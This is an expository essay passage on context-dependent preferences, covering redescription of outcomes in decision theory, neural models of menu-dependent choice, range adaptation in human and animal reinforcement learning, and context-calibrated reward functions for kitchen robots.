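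*When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair before the outcome was known, then switch to the one that was fair afterwards. People might do this because their preferences change over time, or because they apply a rule about fairness to whatever situation they are in. The experimenters looked at the plans people made in advance and whether they wanted to bind themselves, and found more support for the second explanation. An observer of such people would have to record what they chose and when.

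"By a toss" is still a coarse description, since it also covers a coin that favours the daughter 99 times out of 100. The observer could record her chance of winning, p, and try a formula such as

U = 10 + 4p(1 − p)

This gives 11 for a fair coin, 10.04 for the crooked one and 10 for a direct gift. Richard Bradley's *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that one thesis about value can help explain both the appeal of such lotteries and the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. However, the formula could have described any curve. Expected utility theory is supposed to make the value of a lottery rise in proportion to the chance of the better prize, but this requirement rules nothing out once the chance is part of the prize.

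### Maurice stays at home

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells the philosopher John Broome's story of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences are circular, so they can't be represented by giving each of the three options a single number.

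Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. The context here is the option he turns down. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, four numbers are enough:

- home, when Rome was the alternative: 4
- Rome: 3
- mountaineering: 2
- home, when mountaineering was the alternative: 1

All three of his choices now go to the option with the higher number.

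*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines in detail two examples that Amartya Sen gave in 1993 of how the menu can affect a choice. In one, a guest takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, medium or large piece, but takes the small one when only the small and medium pieces are on offer. She never takes the largest piece because she is being polite. Her choices violate a basic condition on choice: if someone picks an option from a larger set, she should still pick it from a smaller set that contains it.

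In Sen's other example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because she has learned something about him. Suppose that tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to her, staying at home 5 and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he keeps cocaine, tea has an expected utility of 9.5. After the offer she is sure that he does, and the expected utility of tea falls to 0. The offer changed her probabilities but not her utilities, as the forecast did for the walker deciding about her umbrella.

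The cake needs a different treatment, because the guest learns nothing from the menu that she couldn't see on the plate. An observer could label each piece by the whole menu ("medium, when small and large were available") or by its rank ("second largest"). Her choices are consistent under either label, but only the rank lets him predict which piece she will choose from four.

### A theory that forbids nothing

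If each option is labelled with the menu it came from, any behaviour can be described as maximising utility. Even a man who picks at random from every menu is a maximiser if the labelled options he picked have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. He can't violate the condition about smaller sets, because no labelled option appears in two sets. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such a redescription, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without some constraint the theory becomes empty, both as a description of behaviour and as advice.

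The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, replies that the supposed violations depend on assuming that utility is a function of material goods. He has a point, since expected utility theory doesn't require a mother to care only about who eats the treat. But this defends particular redescriptions, and an observer still needs a way to tell good redescriptions from bad ones.

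A redescription can fail if we take it seriously. The economist Maurice Allais imagined someone choosing twice between a safer and a riskier lottery, each with stated probabilities. Other writers often present his lotteries as tickets for a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls. Prizes are in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
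| First choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer ticket in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But within each choice, both tickets pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and the two choices differ only in the size of that shared payoff. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff that both tickets share should not affect which one a person takes, so someone who takes the safer ticket in the first choice should also take it in the second.

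In the usual redescription, winning nothing on ball 11 hurts more in the first choice, because the person gave up a certain fortune. "Nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" then count as different outcomes, and the principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin object that this is incomplete. Someone prone to regret would also regret playing safe if ball 7 came up and he missed 500 million. If regret is the gap between what he won and what the other ticket would have paid on the same ball, it is the same in both choices, so it cannot explain why he switches.

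Disappointment explains the choices better than regret does. It depends on how what he won compares with the average value of his own ticket, which for the riskier ticket is 139 million in the first choice and 50 million in the second. Drawing ball 11 is therefore more disappointing in the first choice, and a cautious person would choose as Allais suggested. But the value of a result on ball 11 now depends on what balls 12 to 100 would have paid, which the sure-thing principle rules out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that regret preserves the principle but doesn't explain the choices, and that the reverse is true of disappointment.

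Redescription also creates outcomes that don't fit some of the choices the theory compares. Expected utility theory compares every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. One of the mother's outcomes is "my daughter gets the treat by a fair toss", but if the daughter is certain to get the treat, the toss isn't fair. Maurice's numbers imply that he would prefer "home, when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering, but nobody can offer him that choice, because mountaineering would then be the alternative. Savage's theory has the same problem because it assumes that every consequence can occur in every state, including a six-egg omelet when one of the eggs is rotten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, similar results are possible without that assumption if the theorist adds other structure to the set of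 prospects, so how serious the problem is depends on the version of the theory.

### Which differences count

Broome proposed that an observer should split an outcome in two if, and only if, it would be rational to prefer one version to the other. The mother can probably satisfy this rule, since fairness seems a good reason to prefer a toss. But on Mamou's reading, Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as a single outcome under this rule, so his preferences remain circular. Broome also suggested a variant in which an observer may distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but reason requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in any way that matters.

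In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the problem to attack a popular view of rationality. Moderate followers of David Hume say that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. They do think some combinations of preferences are irrational, and the standard example is a circle. But if no single preference can be criticised, anyone can escape a circle by splitting an outcome, so the ban on circles forbids nothing. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either stop criticising preferences altogether or admit that some are unreasonable in themselves.

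This is a strong argument against leaving redescription unrestricted, but Broome's rule is awkward for anyone trying to learn a utility function. The observer would have to settle what people may reasonably care about before finding out what they do care about. Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" is ambiguous here, since it can mean that a preference fits with a person's other preferences or that the preference is itself justified. An observer deciding whether politeness justifies taking the smaller piece of cake might therefore have to decide why anyone should be polite.

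James Dreier objected in 1996 that a good reason for a person's preferences may not be that person's own reason. Perhaps Maurice does not care about looking cowardly and never noticed that his preferences form a circle. In that case he is inconsistent, even if someone else can invent a good excuse for him. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers "home, when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering. Maurice could never face that choice, but he can still say how he feels about it.

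Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing and she loves Rome, but going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. For her, it is Rome that should count as two outcomes, so Dreier's question about staying at home misses her reason. We can add a third traveller, who thinks mountaineering is a waste of time if she could have seen Rome. An observer who sees only choices between two options cannot tell the three apart. If we assume that the unwelcome comparison has the same effect when all three options are available, they part ways:

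| | What changes value | Ranking when all three are available | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice | home, if he could go mountaineering | Rome, mountaineering, home | Rome |
| Mauricette | Rome, if she could stay at home | mountaineering, home, Rome | mountaineering |
| Third traveller | mountaineering, if she could go to Rome | home, Rome, mountaineering | home |

A redescription can be tested if the observer says in advance how it applies to new menus. If the labels name the whole menu, the observer can't predict choices from a new menu, because "home, when both Rome and mountaineering were available" is a new outcome with its own utility.

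Asking people can help too, but only with simple cases. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that anyone facing Allais's two choices could say whether she regards getting nothing when ball 11 is drawn as one outcome or two. If Baccelli and Mongin had to adopt a rule, they would distinguish outcomes when the person actually has a preference between them, and use Broome's test when finding out is impractical.

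### Reasons and the number of utilities

Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe options by their properties instead of by the situation. In their reason-based account (2016), the context determines which properties matter to a person, but her ranking of bundles of properties stays the same across contexts. She chooses the option whose bundle of relevant properties ranks highest.

The context can affect her choice in two ways. It may change which properties matter, as when a guest is so hungry that she forgets her manners. Or she may always care about a property that relates the option to the context, such as being the largest piece on the plate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists Dietrich and List among those who think a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, not just a summary of what someone chose. They need this view because "cowardly" explains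 Maurice's choice only if cowardice is what bothers him.

If we invented a new property for every choice that didn't fit, this account would predict no more than menu labels do. Its advantage is that the same properties recur in different situations. If a guest avoids the largest piece of cake, an observer can guess that she will also avoid the larger of the last two apples.

Suppose there are 5 outcomes and 30 contexts. Without redescription, the observer has to learn 5 numbers. If he redescribes every outcome in every context, he has to learn 5 × 30 = 150, as many as for a context-relative function with no restrictions. Each of the 150 applies in only one context, so data from one context don't help him learn the numbers for another. With 360 answers, as in the trolley survey, he would have 72 answers for each number without redescription. With full redescription he would have 2.4, and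 none for the numbers in a thirty-first context. If he instead learned 5 basic utilities and a weight for each of three properties, he would have 8 numbers to learn and 45 answers for each. He could also use them in the new context if he could tell which outcomes had which properties there.

Full redescription doesn't provide a common scale either, because people who already know the context still never choose between outcomes from different contexts.

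The numbers grow much faster when the context is the menu. With 20 options, each can appear with any set of one or more of the other 19, which gives 20 × (2¹⁹ − 1), or more than ten million, pairs of an option and a menu.

### Learning utilities that depend on the menu

Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier proposed two ways to learn such a function without a separate number for every combination in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018). They designed both for ranking, then adapted them for choosing in *Learning Choice Functions* (2019). Both use neural networks, which are adjustable formulas that a computer fits to examples. A network scores each option from a list of its features, such as a hotel's price and location, so it can also score options it has never seen. In the 2019 version, it selects every option that scores above a threshold. It can handle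 menus of any size, and the order of the options doesn't matter.

The first design, FETA ("first evaluate then aggregate"), compares options in pairs:

U(x, C) = U₀(x) + average of U₁(x, y) over the other options y

Here C stands for the other options on the menu, U₀ is the option's own score, and U₁(x, y) measures how much the presence of y favours x. Maurice's choices fit this formula if the own scores are 0 for home, 0.3 for Rome and 0.2 for mountaineering. The presence of Rome adds 0.4 to home, the presence of mountaineering adds 0.1 to home, and all other pairs add nothing. Home then beats Rome by 0.4 to 0.3, Rome beats mountaineering by 0.3 to 0.2, and mountaineering beats home by 0.2 to 0.1. With all three available, home scores 0.25, the average of 0.4 and 0.1, while Rome still scores 0.3, so the formula predicts he will go to Rome. For 20 options, the formula needs 20 own scores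 and 380 pair scores instead of ten million numbers.

The saving comes from ignoring any effect that depends on two or more of the other options together. An observer could add terms for groups of two, three or more. Pfannschmidt and colleagues proved that with groups of every size, the formula can produce every possible ranking function for a finite set of options, so it rules out none of them, as with the menu labels. If the formula includes only each option's own score, it is context-free.

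The other design, FATE ("first aggregate then evaluate"), summarises the menu before scoring any option. One network converts each option into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists over the menu. A second network scores each option from its own features and the average. Suppose the summary of a plate of cake is the average size of the pieces, and the model chooses the largest piece that is no bigger than average. From pieces of 100, 200 and 300 grams it chooses the 200, and from 100 and 200 it chooses the 100, as Sen's guest would. But from pieces of 10, 90 and 100 grams it chooses the 10, although Sen's guest would take the second largest, the 90. A network can reduce such mistakes by averaging several quantities instead of one. FATE is faster on long menus because it does not compare every pair of options.

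Psychologists and marketing researchers have found several ways that menus affect choices. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is slightly worse than B makes people more likely to choose B over A. A shop that wants to predict its sales should include this effect in its model. Someone choosing on a customer's behalf should be more careful about including it, because it is hard to see how a worse product that nobody buys makes B better for her. Under Broome's rule, B with the decoy and B without it would count as the same outcome. A network trained only on choices cannot distinguish this case from the polite guest's.

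The 2019 tests compared both designs with models that score each option separately. The main measure was F1, which is 1 if a model selects all the right options and no wrong ones. One task was to select the points on a Pareto front, meaning those that no other point beats overall. Two others used images of handwritten digits, and the model had to select either the digits that occurred only once or the most common digit. The remaining data came from hotel searches on Expedia and from two collections of search queries and documents. These are the F1 scores for four of the tasks:

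| | FETA | FATE | Best separate scoring | Selecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | 0.942 | 0.913 | 0.612 | 0.232 |
| Digits that occur once | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Most common digit | 0.809 | 0.976 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Expedia hotels | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.164 | 0.106 |

On the digit tasks, the separate models did no better than selecting everything, as expected, since an image of a 7 does not show how many other 7s there are. FETA did worse than FATE at identifying the most common digit. Pair scores can show how many other images match a given one, but not whether another digit has more matches.

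These tasks show that the networks can learn a rule that depends on the menu, but the researchers designed the tasks around such rules, and the answers involve no human preferences. The gains were much smaller on the hotel and document data, which Pfannschmidt and colleagues took to mean that the menu has a limited effect there. That is plausible, although the hotel scores are so low that all the models may have lacked information about what guests wanted.

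Later researchers have looked for simpler models whose numbers people can interpret. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2021), Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson let the weight on each feature depend on the average of every feature across the options on offer. For instance, the weight on price may change when the other hotels are expensive. With 10 features, the model has 10 basic weights and 100 numbers that describe how the averages change those weights, regardless of how many menus there are.

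## People and animals that learn a value in one situation and choose in another

Sen's polite guest chooses her cake while the other pieces are still on the plate, but a menu can also affect choices that someone makes much later, when the other options are gone. This can happen when the chooser has to learn by trial and error what an option is worth to her. She tries it in one situation, remembers how good it was, and relies on that memory in another. Here the chooser has to learn the utilities too, whereas in the earlier cases only the observer did. The observer sees only the choices that result from her learning.

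### Eight symbols

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose repeatedly between symbols from an unfamiliar alphabet. The symbols came in four fixed pairs. In one pair people could win €1 or nothing, and in another they could win 10 cents or nothing. The other two pairs involved losses of the same sizes. In every pair, one symbol gave the better result 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Participants had to learn all this from the results, including that the pairs were fixed. They saw each pair 20 times in a session. In half of the trials, 40 of the participants also saw what the rejected symbol would have paid.

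After the second session, the experimenters gave participants a surprise test. They showed them all 28 possible pairs of the eight symbols from that session, four times each, and asked which symbol in each pair had the higher value. Participants saw no results and had no money at stake, but the experimenters encouraged them to choose as if money were at stake.

The symbol that won 10 cents 75% of the time was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the symbol that won €1 25% of the time was worth 25 cents. Yet participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons in which it appeared, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41%. These figures cover comparisons with all the other symbols, but participants also tended to prefer the 7.5-cent symbol when the two appeared together.

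An observer could still explain this with a context-free utility function for money. If winning nothing is worth 0 and €1 is worth less than three times as much as 10 cents, then 0.75 × U(10 cents) is greater than 0.25 × U(€1). The value of additional money would have to fall remarkably fast, but the theory allows this.

Another pair of symbols rules this explanation out. One carried a 25% chance of losing 10 cents and the other a 25% chance of winning 10 cents, and otherwise nothing was won or lost. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the winning symbol, whatever the shape of their utility function. But participants chose the losing symbol 56% of the time and the winning one 42% of the time. The losing symbol had been the better one in its original pair, and the winning symbol had been the worse one in its pair.

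Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri published a larger study in 2021, *Two sides of the same coin*, with eight versions of the task and 100 people in each. Some pairs of symbols paid 10 points or nothing, and others paid 1 point or nothing. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. In one comparison, a symbol that paid 10 points 25% of the time, for an average of 2.5, appeared with one that paid 1 point 75% of the time, for an average of 0.75. Participants chose the better symbol only 42% of the time, less often than chance, although this rate varied a great deal between individuals. They had still learned from the task, since they chose correctly in 69% of the learning trials and 62% of the test as a whole.

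A separate group, Gold and colleagues, found a similar reversal in 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. When the better symbol from a losing pair appeared with the worse symbol from a winning pair, participants chose the one with the higher average payoff only 40% of the time.

### Range adaptation

In a standard model of learning by trial and error, a person keeps a running estimate of what each symbol is worth. After every result, she moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

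new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

If α is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0, a result of 1 raises the estimate to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. With enough trials, the estimate settles near the average result. A person who learned like this would make some mistakes but would not systematically prefer the symbol that pays less.

Range adaptation changes what counts as the result. The learner records each payoff by where it falls between the worst and the best payoff in its context:

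rescaled payoff = (payoff − worst) / (best − worst)

Winning 10 points counts as 1 when the possible outcomes are 0 and 10, and so does winning 1 point when they are 0 and 1. The symbol that gives 10 points 25% of the time therefore ends up with an estimate of 0.25, and the symbol that gives 1 point 75% of the time with 0.75. In a losing pair, avoiding a loss also counts as 1, because 0 is the best possible outcome.

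If people rescaled payoffs completely, the size of a win would make no difference in the test. It did make some difference, so Bavard and colleagues used a mixture:

learned value = w × rescaled payoff + (1 − w) × actual payoff in euros

The weight w varied from person to person and averaged 0.5. For someone with exactly that weight, the eight symbols come out as follows:

| Symbol | Average payoff (€) | Average rescaled payoff | Learned value |
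|---|---|---|---|
| wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| wins €1, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| wins 10 cents, 75% | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| wins 10 cents, 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| loses 10 cents, 25% | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| loses 10 cents, 75% | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| loses €1, 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| loses €1, 75% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The 7.5-cent symbol now scores higher than the 25-cent symbol (0.41 versus 0.25), and the symbol that sometimes loses 10 cents scores higher than the one that sometimes wins 10 cents (0.36 versus 0.14). Little rescaling is enough to produce these reversals. The first appears whenever w is above about 0.26, and the second whenever it is above about 0.09.

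People rescaled more when they knew more about the context. The average weight was 0.34 among participants who saw only the results of their own choices and 0.58 in the group who sometimes saw both results. Actual payoffs predicted choices better in the first half of a learning session, and rescaled payoffs predicted them better in the second half. Participants who had noticed that the pairs were fixed, and how many there were, also tended to have higher weights, although the relationship was weak. In this test, an experienced and attentive person's choices could therefore be a worse guide to what the options are worth than a beginner's.

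### The pleasure of choosing the best

Molinaro and Collins suggest that people don't rescale payoffs at all. They imagine someone who orders chocolate ice cream, her favourite of the two flavours that the cart usually sells, and then discovers that it also has pistachio, which she likes even more. The chocolate suddenly seems less satisfying. If vanilla is worth 2 to her, chocolate 6 and pistachio 10, range adaptation lowers the rescaled value of the chocolate from 1 to (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. On their account, she wanted the best ice cream available and has failed to get it. They give reaching the goal a value of its own:

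learned value = w × (1 if the choice was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × payoff

The two explanations make similar predictions for most experiments, and for the 2018 data this formula is equivalent to the mixture that Bavard and colleagues used. Comparisons of how well the formulas fit therefore gave mixed results. Molinaro and Collins estimated that their own formula best described 34% of participants in the study of 800 people, compared with 19% for plain range adaptation. The shares were 50% and 39%, respectively, in Gold's data, and 45% and 52% in the 2018 data. Other models best described the rest.

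They therefore designed an experiment in which the predictions differ. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol that paid about 14 points, a middle one that paid about 50 and a high one that paid about 86. Participants always saw what every available symbol paid. All three symbols of a set appeared together 20 times. The middle symbol also appeared 20 times with only the low one in the first set, and 20 times with only the high one in the second.

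Under range adaptation, the two middle symbols should be equally attractive, because (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5 in both sets. If reaching the goal matters, the first should be more attractive, because it was the best available symbol in 20 of its 40 appearances and the second never was. Participants chose the first symbol over the second 76% of the time.

Range adaptation can explain this result if people treated each pair as a separate context. The first middle symbol would then count as 1 when it appeared with the low symbol, and the second would count as 0 when it appeared with the high one. To discourage people from seeing the pairs that way, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment with another 50 people, in which the third symbol and its payoff stayed on the screen but couldn't be selected. They found the same preference, both in this experiment and when they repeated the original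 with 55 new people. Participants could still have ignored the symbol they couldn't choose, but the control result is harder to explain by range adaptation alone.

Range adaptation also has difficulty explaining how people treat the middle option of three. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* explains that the formula uses only the best and worst payoffs, however many options there are. An option halfway between them should therefore be halfway in attractiveness. But in an experiment by Bavard and Palminteri, people didn't choose middle options much more often than the lowest ones. Bavard and Palminteri accounted for this by bending the rescaled values into a curve. Molinaro and Collins's formula predicts the pattern without a curve, since a middle option is never the best of three. However, Molinaro and Collins didn't have the experiment's data, so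 they only simulated it.

To correct for the distortion from range adaptation, an observer needs to know the best and worst payoffs in the context where the person learned. If the person's goal was to pick the best option, the observer needs to know which other options were available each time.

Asking people how much they value each option doesn't solve the problem. Molinaro and Collins had participants estimate each symbol's value from 0 to 100. Participants rated the first middle symbol at about 56 and the second at about 39, although both had earned them around 50 points every time.

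### Food first met when hungry

The context can also be the chooser's own state. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik trained twelve wild-caught starlings to peck keys of two colours for food. The birds met one key when they were hungry and the other when they had recently eaten. Both keys gave the same food and the same number of rewards. When the birds could choose between the keys, they preferred the one they had used when they were hungrier.

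A bird sensibly values food more when it is hungry. Suppose a portion is worth 10 to a starling when it is hungry and 4 when it is fed, and the starling learns about the red key while hungry and the green key while fed. If its estimates settle at 10 for red and 4 for green, it will prefer red later, even though both keys now offer food of the same value.

In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik report that starlings preferred the food source they associated with greater hunger, however hungry they were when tested. They also ran experiments in which the sources had different delays and, as they put it in the subtitle, starlings can prefer long over short delays to food. Favouring one source is harmless when the food and delays are identical, but when the delays differ it can make a bird wait longer for the same food.

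Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer found in 2006 that locusts behave similarly. According to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, which summarises the result, grasshoppers (the group that includes locusts) prefer food they ate when they were low on energy, regardless of how hungry they are during the test. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, a review of research on starlings, reports consistent results from experiments with pigeons and fish. Such different animals are unlikely to share elaborate reasoning, so a simple learning rule is a more plausible explanation. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes one in which the size of the correction after each reward depends on the animal's state. In simulations using this rule, both hungry and nearly satisfied animals prefer the option they learned about when hungry.

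Effort has a similar effect. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings had to make either four or 16 one-metre flights to earn the same reward. They later preferred the signal associated with the 16 flights, although an observer who assumed that birds dislike effort would expect the opposite.

An animal's earlier choices can affect its preferences, as its state can. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally preferred two shrimps to one. They then gave cuttlefish six consecutive choices between one shrimp and none, with a small reward for choosing the one. Afterwards the cuttlefish chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Other cuttlefish that received six small shrimps without having to choose still preferred two,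 so having eaten enough does not explain the change. Like the participants with their 10-cent symbol, the cuttlefish seem to have carried over the value an option had when it was the best available.

### What an observer would learn

An observer who doesn't know how the starling in the example above was trained would see it peck the red key 71% of the time (10 / (10 + 4) = 0.71). If he assumed proportional choice, he would conclude that the red key's food is two and a half times as good as the green key's. If he bought food for a flock on that basis, he would pay extra for food that is no better. He would infer the opposite utilities from a bird with the opposite training.

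The bird's preference depends on the context in which it learned, so he could miss this dependence even if he records how hungry the bird is at each choice. If it prefers red just as strongly when hungry as when fed, he will find no sign that context matters and will conclude that a context-free function is enough. Splitting the data by context worked for the drivers because the relevant situation was present when they chose. Here he would have to know the bird's history or train new birds with the colours swapped.

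A program that learned from the symbol test and then chose on a participant's behalf would make a similar mistake. Each time it picked the 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one, the participant would lose 17.5 cents on average.

### A limited brain

The usual argument for adaptation is that a nerve cell can signal only a limited range of values. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* compares adaptation to the way cells in the retina adjust their response to the surrounding light. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* notes that such adjustment improves discrimination and that studies of economic choice suggest something similar happens with rewards.

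Suppose a cell has 11 distinguishable firing rates. If they have to cover every payoff from nothing to €1, each step represents 10 cents, so the cell responds the same way to 2 cents and 4 cents. If it adjusts to a context where payoffs run from nothing to 10 cents, each step represents 1 cent, so it responds differently to 2 cents and 4 cents. But the highest rate now stands for 10 cents in one context and €1 in another. Unless the brain also keeps track of the context, it will confuse these two payoffs.

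In the 2018 experiment, participants who rescaled more did better with the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the test. We can estimate the size of this trade-off with the exponential choice rule, setting β at about 6.7 per euro to match the average fit. A person who has learned the actual averages will choose the 7.5-cent symbol over the 2.5-cent one only 58% of the time, because a difference of 5 cents has little effect on her choice. With w at 0.5, she will choose it 86% of the time and earn an extra 1.4 cents per choice.

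If she later chooses between the 7.5-cent and 25-cent symbols, the same rescaling makes her pick the better one 25% of the time instead of 76%, which costs her an average of 8.9 cents per choice. If she faces only these two kinds of choice, rescaling earns her more overall when the original pair comes up more than about six times as often as the new one.

LNC2, Palminteri's laboratory in Paris, argues that the brain doesn't know what its next task will be, so the gain in the current task makes up for occasional difficulty in generalising. That is plausible if options usually appear alongside the same alternatives as when people first learned about them. The experiments don't show how often that happens in ordinary life, because the researchers decided how many choices of each kind to offer. A similar defence may apply to starlings. If a bird is usually in the same state when it returns to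 a source as when it found it, the value it remembers will usually be about right.

### Value or error

Even if adaptation helps on average, a person who picks the 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one has made a mistake. We can say this because the experimenters set the payoffs and asked people to pick the symbol with the highest value. Most records of choices don't include a standard like this for judging whether a choice was a mistake.

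Suppose a hiker first ate barley soup in a mountain hut, when she was cold and exhausted, and first ate tomato soup after a large lunch. Years later, she always orders the barley soup. She may remember it as tastier than it is and never order the tomato soup often enough to learn otherwise. Or she may enjoy the barley soup more because it reminds her of the mountains. Someone ordering for her should suggest the tomato soup in the first case and the barley soup in the second, but her past orders would be the same in both. An observer could record "soup that recalls the mountains" as a separate outcome, but would first have to know that the memory matters to her.

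Molinaro and Collins's explanation makes it harder to tell people's mistakes from their real preferences. If people enjoy picking the best option, a participant who was pleased to win 10 cents was right about her pleasure, but she would be mistaken to expect the same symbol to please her as much in a new pair, where it may be the worse choice.

Researchers can also mistake consistent choices for errors. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, looked at reports that animals break economists' rules of consistent choice, for instance by changing their preference between two good food sources when a poorer third one is available. Unlike a person, a starling can't be told about the food sources and has to learn about each one by eating from it, so birds with different sources available may differ in how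 hungry they are when they choose. If hunger changes which source is better for them, their choices are consistent once the observer includes hunger in the context.

An experimenter can separate the effects of present need and memory by varying hunger during learning and hunger during the test independently, as Pompilio and Kacelnik did. To find out whether a person's preference is a mistake by her own standards, he could tell her what both symbols pay and let her choose again. If he described only the 25-cent symbol, she might switch to it just because it was described. Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues found in 2023 that people give too little weight to values learned from experience when one of the options comes with a description, according to a summary of the *RANGE Project*, which was funded by the French national research agency (ANR).

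He could serve the hiker both soups regularly on days when she is equally hungry. A preference that came only from an outdated estimate should fade as she gets used to the tomato soup. If it lasts, she may like the flavour or the memory. A blind tasting would show whether she likes the flavour, but it would also take away her enjoyment if that came from the memory.

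## Robots and vehicles whose learned rewards change with the situation

An experimenter can serve the hiker both soups on as many days as the experiment requires, but someone building a robot can't watch people in every situation the robot will meet. What the builder learns in one situation therefore has to help in others. Roboticists usually use the term "reward function" for a utility function that a system learns to pursue. Builders can keep part of this function constant and let the rest change with the context, but they have to decide which part to keep constant.

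### A separate reward for each situation

Suppose a robot carries things around a kitchen, and the woman who lives there cares about its distance from the stove, d, and from her laptop, l. Each distance runs from 0 to 1. The builder could learn separate weights for each context:

R(d, l; X) = w₁(X) × d + w₂(X) × l

She might want weights of 0 and 1 when the stove is off, and 2 and 1 when it is on high. From her answers while the stove is off, the builder would learn that its distance doesn't matter then, but not that the weight on distance should rise to 2 when the stove is on high. If the stove has eight settings and the robot may hold any of four utensils, there are 32 contexts with two weights each, or 64 weights in all. Each answer helps with only the two weights for its own context because, as with full redescription, nothing learned in one context carries over to another.

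This structure doesn't assume that anything stays constant, so it can suit a builder who has few contexts and plenty of data for each. A builder with more contexts or less data can instead look for a pattern in the weights. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) estimates how drivers trade safety against progress in different traffic situations, then uses a regression tree to predict the trade-off in new ones. A regression tree sorts situations into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the same number for every situation in a group. If drivers gave safety a weight of 0.8 at several crowded junctions, a tree could predict 0.8 for a crowded junction that isn't in the data. The prediction may be wrong if the new junction differs in a way the tests don't cover, such as ice on the road.

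### A stove that matters only when it is hot

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that people's priorities often stay the same when the context changes. The woman in the kitchen wants the robot to be safe whether the stove is on or off. What changes is how much its distance from the stove matters for safety. Their method therefore keeps the weights constant and lets the context reshape each feature:

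R(s) = θ₁ × φ₁′(s) + θ₂ × φ₂′(s) + …

Here s describes the whole scene, including the heat of the stove. Each θ is a constant weight, and each φ′ is a "calibrated feature", which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the robot respects one concern in its present context. For the stove, their simulated users had the following function, where d is the distance and h is the heat:

φ′ = 1 if h = 0, and otherwise (d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3, cut off at 0 and 1

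| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off (h = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half heat (h = 0.5) | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Full heat (h = 1) | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

Suppose the robot can pass the stove at a distance of 0.8 and score 0.9 for staying away from the laptop, or pass the stove at a distance of 1 and score 0.4 for the laptop. If both weights are 1 and the stove is off, the first route is worth 1.9 and the second is worth 1.4. At full heat, the first is worth 0.24 + 0.9 = 1.14 and the second is still worth 1.4, so the robot should take the second route. For someone whose weight on the stove is 0.5, the first route is better even at full heat, because it is worth 1.02 and the second is worth 0.9. The robot can use the same stove function for both people and has to learn only their weights.

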